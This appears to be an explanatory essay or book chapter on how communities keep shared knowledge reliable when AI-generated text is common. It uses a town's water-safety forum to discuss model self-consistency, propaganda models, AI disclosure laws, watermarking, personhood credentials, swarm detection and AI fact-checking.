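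More consistent models are not always more reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that a model's agreement with itself only weakly predicted whether it was right. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the difficult science questions it attempted, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate. Some of the consistent mistakes also appeared in Claude models, so asking a second company's chatbot would not have exposed them.

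Wang and colleagues found that challenging a unanimous answer can provide information that counting votes cannot. When the model searched for evidence against its own answer and then answered again, it changed between 14.0% and 26.5% of its wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. A resident can similarly ask a chatbot to look for test results that contradict its answer. If the chatbot changes its answer, the resident has good reason to doubt the first one. If it does not, the resident has learned less, because most of the wrong answers in the study did not change either.

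The comparison with people also depends on what each speaker can observe. Ten neighbours may read the same newspaper and all dislike the water company, but if they all report that their water came out brown this morning, their shared opinions matter little, because each saw water from their own tap. Three chatbots that call the water safe may all depend on one report from the water company, in which case their agreement is no more reliable than that report.

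## Keeping a community's shared knowledge reliable

One resident can avoid a false belief about the town's water by opening a laboratory report or asking a chatbot for contrary evidence. Whether the town as a whole believes the truth also depends on who tests the water, who hears the results and what happens when somebody gets them wrong.

### What a community needs

Collective epistemic health is a community's capacity to spread truths, correct errors and know whom to rely on. A town can hold true beliefs and still lack this capacity. If all its residents believe the water is safe because nobody questions the water company, they will keep believing it after a pipe starts leaching lead.

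To keep its shared knowledge reliable, a town needs varied sources, such as a company laboratory, a university one and neighbours with their own kits, so that one faulty instrument can't mislead everybody. It needs speakers who answer for their errors, because those speakers have a reason to check before they speak. It also needs corrections that reach the people who believed the mistakes, which a note at the bottom of a week-old discussion rarely does. Finally, residents need to know whom to rely on, because a good laboratory doesn't help people who trust the loudest account on the forum instead.

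Marchal and colleagues call measuring collective epistemic health an open problem, partly because some harms, such as people losing their own skills, may take years to appear. Researchers could measure parts of it, for instance by recording how long a wrong reading for lead keeps circulating after the laboratory withdraws it.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, treats justification as spread across a community. Most members may rely on sources they have found reliable, but in their own field they have a duty to understand why a claim is true. Hila worries that accurate chatbots will weaken this arrangement, because people who can get a correct answer without understanding it have less reason to understand it. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, and Hardwig's physicists show that a group can know a great deal that no single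 member fully understands. But each part of their experiment had somebody who understood it. If the town's engineers also took their nitrate figures from a chatbot, nobody would be able to notice when it was wrong.

### Why individual caution is not enough

Checking a claim takes time or money from the person who does it, but benefits everyone who hears the result. Suppose a laboratory test costs €60 and the answer is worth €20 to each of 500 households. The town would gain €10,000 in value for €60, but no single household has a reason to pay for the test.

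The problem remains even if the answer is worth more to each household than the test costs. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Let the test cost *k* and be worth *v* to each of *n* households, who decide separately and would all rather somebody else paid. In the equilibrium where every household is equally likely to test, the chance that nobody does is

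(*k*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If the test costs €60 and is worth €100 to each household, the water goes untested 36% of the time with two households and almost 60% of the time with 500. Adding people makes it less likely that anybody checks. The model assumes that households can't talk to one another or share the bill. Real neighbours can, but strangers on a forum may not be able to.

Generated text makes the imbalance worse, because an operator can produce ten more claims for less than it costs to check one. If every resident were urged to be more careful, hundreds of people would repeat the same check or, as Levy fears, become suspicious of honest neighbours. A town does better to pay for one good test and make sure people hear about it.

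### When less communication helps

Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used computer simulations to show that sharing all evidence as widely and quickly as possible can make a community less reliable. He adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, in which people repeatedly choose between a familiar option, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, everyone picks the option that currently seems better, observes the results, sees the results of the people they are connected to, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

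Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results with groups arranged in a circle, where each person saw only two neighbours' results. The circles took longer to settle on an answer but were right more often. When everyone sees the same unlucky early results, they may all abandon the new option at once, and then nobody produces the evidence that would have shown its merit. In a circle, someone who hasn't seen those results keeps testing the option.

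For example, suppose a new household filter works 60% of the time and an old one works 50% of the time. Residents think the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and are initially 75% confident that it is better. Each failure multiplies the odds that it is better by 2/3 and each success by 3/2, so they will give up once failures outnumber successes by three. If 27 households each try it once and share all their results, there is a 7% chance that the whole town gives up on the better filter. If they form three groups of nine that do not share results with each other, each group has a 10% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. Any group that continues using the filter can later convince the others.

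This result depends heavily on the assumptions that everyone is honest, nobody tries an option they think is worse, and evidence about an option appears only when somebody chooses it. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the options are nearly equal or the samples and groups are small. Otherwise, more communication works at least as well and is faster.

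The model applies better to choosing a water filter than to judging whether the water is safe. A laboratory can measure lead whatever people believe, so an early false alarm need not stop the evidence from coming in. The evidence could stop, though, if the council, whether worried or reassured, stopped paying for tests.

### A propagandist who shares only real evidence

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner added a propagandist to the same kind of model. Scientists run studies and share the results, policymakers learn from some of the scientists, and the propagandist wants the policymakers to prefer the worse option. The propagandist never invents data, but uses strategies that the tobacco industry had used. One is to pass on only those of the scientists' own studies that happened to favour the worse option. Another is to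 fund further studies and publish only those that favour it.

In many simulations the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers, updating rationally on everything they saw, became confident of the opposite. The policymakers' only error was to treat the propagandist's selection as an ordinary sample. Small studies made it easier to mislead them. Suppose again that the new filter works 60% of the time, and that researchers have 1,000 trials to spend. If they run 100 studies of ten trials each, the filter will fail more often than it works in about 17 of them, and the maker of the old filter can share all 17. If they run ten studies of 100 trials each, there will usually be no such study to share. Weatherall and colleagues also found that journalists who report both sides equally can mislead the public in much the same way, by giving the misleading studies more prominence than their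 numbers justify.

The same could happen on the forum. Imagine that 100 neighbours independently test the water with kits that are right 70% of the time. If the water is safe, about 30 will find that it isn't. An operator asks ten of those 30 to post their results. All ten are honest, human residents who ran separate tests. A resident who multiplies the ten likelihood ratios gets 4,784. But at least ten alarming results were almost certain to turn up whether or not the water was safe, so the correct ratio is about 1. No check on the posters would reveal the problem, because the resident needs to know about the other 90 tests.

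The model assumes that policymakers never learn to distrust the propagandist and that the scientists ignore the propaganda. The simulations show that selective sharing can work without lies or irrational hearers, but not how often it works, since people sometimes notice when a speaker has a stake in the matter.

### Adding AI to the models

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson 2025) models a community whose members can learn from the full range of sources or, more cheaply, from an AI system that reproduces mainstream views and leaves out unusual ones. In the default version, making the AI source 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. Peterson assumed that AI systems leave out unusual views, so the figure measures how harmful that omission would be. A chatbot that raised an unusual possibility, such as a rare contaminant nobody had thought of, would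 have the opposite effect.

If every household asked the same chatbot how well the new filter was working, and it summarised everyone's results, a town of loosely connected groups would in effect become fully connected. Zollman's result suggests that residents would then learn faster but would also be more likely to give up on the filter together.

Simulated communities could also help test defences. Schroeder and colleagues propose placing AI agents in an artificial social network, to find out which swarms a detector misses. Marchal and colleagues suggest simulating an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event, to see whether the agents notice and repair the damage. Such tests are less informative when the simulated agents are less realistic, and an operator may invent a tactic that the researchers did not think of.

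### Disclosure laws

Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves are meant to stop those systems from passing as human. A resident who knows that a chatbot wrote a post can at least ask how reliable that chatbot is.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), companies that provide AI systems, including bots on social networks, must design them to tell people that they are dealing with AI. AI agents should also reveal on whose behalf they are acting. Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to add these marks, a period that has just ended (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or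 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

Anyone who uses AI to write published text on a matter of public interest must label it as AI-generated. Public health and local matters both count, so posts about a town's water could qualify. The label isn't required if a person has reviewed the substance of the text, including its facts, and somebody holds editorial responsibility. This exception is sensible because having a person who answers for the claim is worth more to the reader than a label.

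Another exception helps the operator more, because it exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity from the labelling duty. A neighbour with a grudge against the water company could have a chatbot write ten posts and publish them under ten names without labelling any of them. The duty on providers to announce an AI system doesn't help either, because it concerns direct interaction, and here a person is passing on the text. A firm hired to do the same thing would be breaking the law, but the authorities would have to find it before they could enforce the duty. Platforms that merely carry the posts have no duty under Article 50, although the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels.

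California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 (Hernandez, *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California*, 2026). As passed in 2024, it covered images, video and audio but not text, so it did not apply to forum posts. *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) described a problem with the tools meant to let people check content. Legislators soon rewrote much of the Act. An amendment enacted on 30 September removed the threshold of one million monthly users, extending the law to small providers, and changed the rules on detection and provenance (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). From 2027, large businesses in the state will have to disclose their AI chatbots (Focal News, *California's 2027 Law Blitz*, 2026), but this rule does not cover an anonymous account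 about tap water, because such an account is not a business's chatbot.

China places more of the burden on platforms. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI content and hidden ones in the file data. Platforms must look for the hidden labels and tell readers when a post is, or may be, AI-generated. This helps when an author forgets to add a label, but people can remove hidden labels, and text copied into a forum loses its file data.

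All these laws have the most effect on people who obey them. The earlier forum had 50 human posts, 90% of them true, and 50 AI posts, 30% of them true. Suppose that ten of the AI posts come from honest operators and nine of them are true, while only six of the other 40 are. Once the honest operators add labels, readers can rely on the labelled posts as much as on human ones. But only 57% of the unlabelled posts (51 of 90) are true, compared with 60% of all posts before the law. A reader who takes a missing label as a sign of a human author will trust those posts far too much.

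Operators also have a motive to avoid labels. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports a Cambridge researcher's remark that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. So an honest water engineer's bot may lose readers if it is labelled, while an unlabelled rumour keeps its readers.

### Marks that show where content came from

Provenance is a record of where content came from and what has happened to it since. The main technique for text is watermarking, which Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding words instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who has the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

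Confidence that a text is watermarked grows with the number of free word choices in it. In a simplified case where each choice is between two equally good words, a text written without the key would match it on ten choices by luck about once in 1,000 times, and on twenty about once in a million. "My water came out brown this morning" contains hardly any free choices. Uuk reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, below which a watermark might harm the quality of the text. Many forum posts are shorter than that. Factual passages also carry weaker watermarks, because there is only one right word for a fact such as the lead reading.

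A watermark in a longer post shows that Claude was probably involved. Its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the post, since another company's model would use a different key and a complete rewrite removes the watermark. A detected watermark can also mislead readers about honest speakers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy up their own drafts could mark them as AI-generated. Anthropic replies, in effect, that light corrections leave too little of the watermark to detect, but it confirms that translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Readers could therefore mistake a migrant's translated report for a machine's, a mistake that AI detectors can already cause.

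A watermark also cannot show whether ten posts are independent. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, so it looks the same whether ten neighbours each asked Claude for help with a post or one operator asked it for all ten. This protects people's privacy, but it also means the watermark can suggest only that the posts came from the same model, not that they came from the same operator.

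Companies attach signed notes to photographs and other files about how someone made or edited them. A camera's signature could show that a picture of brown water is a real photograph taken on Tuesday, but not that the water came from the tap or that nobody stirred soil into the glass. Marchal and colleagues point out that people can mislead with genuine images taken out of context, and that many uses of AI are harmless.

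Ordinary readers may not learn even this much. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency" because software can read the mark but people looking at the content can't see it. In August, Anthropic was still preparing its detection service. A forum could check content for its members and display the results, but it would need a separate check for each company's key.

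Marchal and colleagues want provenance to show who created something and on whose authority. AI agents would carry cryptographic credentials listing their owner, model and perhaps main training data, and would keep signed records of what they asked one another. Such records could reveal that ten accounts were acting for one owner, which a watermark can't. They could also let a government or an employer trace everything a person publishes, a danger that Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who wants to deceive people would use agents without credentials, so the system would work only where platforms refused to admit such agents.

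### One party posing as many

John Douceur studied the general problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), named after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He asked how a member of a network could tell whether two names belonged to different parties if members knew one another only through the messages they exchanged.

One way to limit false names is to set a task for every name, such as a puzzle that an ordinary computer can only just solve in a minute. But someone with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest member can run fifty names. Everybody also has to receive the task at the same moment, because otherwise one computer can solve the puzzle for one name after another without limit. Another way is to let accepted members vouch for new ones. But if three members' word is enough, an operator who gets three false names accepted can use them to admit any number of others.

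Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate. AI has weakened tests that rely on human effort, such as writing a thoughtful introduction, because a model can write a thousand of them.

The result applies to parties who can only exchange messages, but residents of a town can also meet. A librarian who gives one login to each person who comes to the desk is the kind of authority that Douceur said a network would need. Somebody has to run the desk, though, and newcomers have to trust that person. Vouching also works better when the people who vouch have met the newcomer.

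### Proof of being one person

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Personhood Credentials*. A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, after a check that AI systems can't pass remotely, such as an in-person appointment. Cryptography then gives the holder a different pseudonym on every website. Neither the issuer nor the websites can link those pseudonyms, even if they compare records.

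The credential would stop an operator from buying ten forum accounts for a few cents each. It would also restore part of the reputation argument, because someone banned for inventing contamination stories could not return under a new name. Users would therefore have something to lose by lying, even while anonymous.

Such a credential would not show that a speaker is honest, or even that a person wrote the post, because its holder can paste in a chatbot's output. People could also rent out their credentials or have them stolen. Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking accounts from time to time, but this detects a stolen credential more easily than one its owner has rented out.

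It also would not show that speakers are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one operator controls all ten posts and makes the same claim whether or not it is true, and a separate 1% chance that all ten posts repeat one leaflet, which is as reliable as a single poster. With the earlier figures for the posters' accuracy, ten unanimous posts then have a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. If credentials cut the chance of a single operator to one in 10,000, the ratio rises only to about 11, because ten real people can still have read the same leaflet. If the resident could also rule out the leaflet, the ratio would be about 268. How much credentials help therefore depends on which other sources of dependence remain.

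### Anonymity, exclusion and central control

Requiring real names would go further and make every poster personally accountable. It would also silence some of the people the town most needs to hear from, such as a water company employee who has seen a bad test result. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-identity rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and they recommend verified accounts that can still post anonymously. A personhood credential makes this possible in principle, but an employee who fears dismissal may not trust the system to keep them anonymous, and may therefore stay silent.

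Any verification scheme also excludes people. Millions of people online lack identity documents, and using biometric checks instead, such as iris scans, carries privacy risks. The people left out may have evidence nobody else has. If tenants in the oldest houses are the least likely to have identity documents and the most likely to have lead pipes, a forum for verified members could exclude the people whose water is unsafe.

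Whoever issues the credentials can also refuse or withdraw them, so a council that ran the only scheme could shut out its critics without deleting any posts. Several competing issuers would make this harder, but a person could then collect one credential from each. With five issuers, one operator could hold five accounts, which a town forum could reasonably accept because it is far fewer than the thousands an operator might otherwise create. The forum could also let unverified people post, with a note that nobody has checked whether the account belongs to a separate person. Readers could then give such posts less weight when judging how many people hold a view, while still following up a specific claim about a particular street.

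### Detecting coordinated accounts

Platforms can check directly whether accounts are acting independently by looking for coordination, without anyone having to decide what is true about the water. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously run detectors for suspiciously similar accounts, with public audits.

Honest people often post similar things at the same time for a good reason. If a water main bursts, forty neighbours may complain within the hour in nearly the same words, and a detector that uses only timing and wording could wrongly flag them as a swarm. Suppose a platform sees 1,000 sudden bursts of similar posts a year, of which swarm operators cause 20. A detector that catches 80% of the operators' bursts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 16 bursts correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three-quarters of its alarms will be false. Schroeder and colleagues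 therefore want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to let its owner contest the decision.

Operators will adapt, for example by training swarms to imitate the pattern of real protests, so the realistic aim is to make manipulation more expensive and riskier. Platforms may not want to do even that, since fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. To counter this incentive, Schroeder and colleagues propose excluding platforms that fail to comply from advertising markets or app stores. They acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers to punish platforms selectively.

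They also suggest optional "AI shields", which would label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. Users would decide how strict their shields are, so no central body would remove anything. But if the shields learned from users' reports, a swarm could report honest users and approve its own posts. The detectors and shields are still only proposals, and there is no evidence yet that they would catch the adaptive swarms Schroeder and colleagues describe.

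### Knowledge sanctuaries

Correcting errors requires something to check claims against. Marchal and colleagues worry that AI agents will fill the web with text that other agents then learn from, so that even fact-checkers find only repetitions of the claim they are checking. They propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them locally and internationally.

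A sanctuary would restore a chain of testimony that ends, as Hardwig required, with somebody who has the evidence. For the resident, a useful sanctuary would be a public archive at the town library that holds every water test, including those that found nothing unusual, with the date, place and laboratory's name. The archive would expose the propagandist who shares only ten alarming results out of 100, which no label or credential could do. It would also give chatbots a better source.

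Residents can use a sanctuary to learn what nitrate does to infants, but not what is in their pipes this week, because it holds foundational knowledge and careful vetting takes time. If a sanctuary contains a mistake, everybody who consults it will make the same one, with more confidence than before. It therefore needs a public record of corrections, and residents should keep some tests that do not depend on it. Somebody must also decide what goes in. Marchal and colleagues recognise that standards of evidence differ between cultures, and they want communities to have a say in how others represent their knowledge, but they do not explain how a sanctuary should settle a dispute between a community and a laboratory. Nobody has tested whether sanctuaries improve what people believe, although libraries and scientific archives give some reason for optimism.

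### AI fact-checkers

The main reason to use AI to check claims is that it can check many of them quickly. A newspaper's fact-checker may need a day for one rumour, while a model can compare thousands of posts with published test results in minutes. Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to collect evidence, trace images and keep reference works up to date. They also imagine an assistant that sits in on a consultation with an expert, explains the jargon and suggests questions. It could do the same for a resident at a meeting with the water company.

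There is evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated none of them false.

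Simple verdicts did worse in *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment* (2024), by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its judgements did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and false headlines more when it was unsure. The experiment used an early model, and today's are more accurate, but people could still misread "unsure" as "possibly true".

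*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* objects to giving AI a central role at all. To know that a process for spotting misinformation is reliable, its designers must know that what it flags is misinformation, but to know that, they need a reliable process. Expert consensus does not fully solve this problem, because experts sometimes agree for practical reasons, their views change, and the questions on which they firmly agree are rarely the ones people argue about. The paper adds that AI tends to recognise misinformation by its general features, so it may pass a well-written falsehood and block a truth that looks suspicious.

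The circularity is less of a problem for claims about tap water, because a laboratory can settle many of them without anyone classifying posts. Human fact-checkers face it too, since they also need some way of knowing that their methods work. Errors made at scale are a stronger reason for concern. Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts are true and a checker is right about 95% of both true and false ones. It will flag 95 false posts and 45 true ones, so about a third of its flags will be wrong. If one system does this for every platform and deletes what it flags, the people who wrote those 45 posts have nowhere else to object, and other people never see the posts that could have exposed the error.

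The paper favours a network of human intermediaries, such as journalists, bloggers and civic groups, who pass on what experts find and challenge one another's mistakes. They know what their audiences care about and whom those audiences trust, so they can often make good information credible where an official verdict would not. AI can be one intermediary among many. The paper acknowledges that open debate can fail, since a persuasive minority can convert people to a falsehood, or a mistaken majority can find better excuses for its view. Its claim that specialisation tends to produce good intermediaries is plausible but untested, and some places may lack them, such as a small town that has lost its only newspaper.

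Speed matters most when a false reassurance could make people ill within hours, because a debate among intermediaries would come too late. For most claims, a forum could let an AI system attach the relevant laboratory report to a post, leave the post up, and invite its author and other residents to dispute whether the report applies. Mistakes would then be visible, and a neighbour who knew that the report covered a different reservoir could correct the system.
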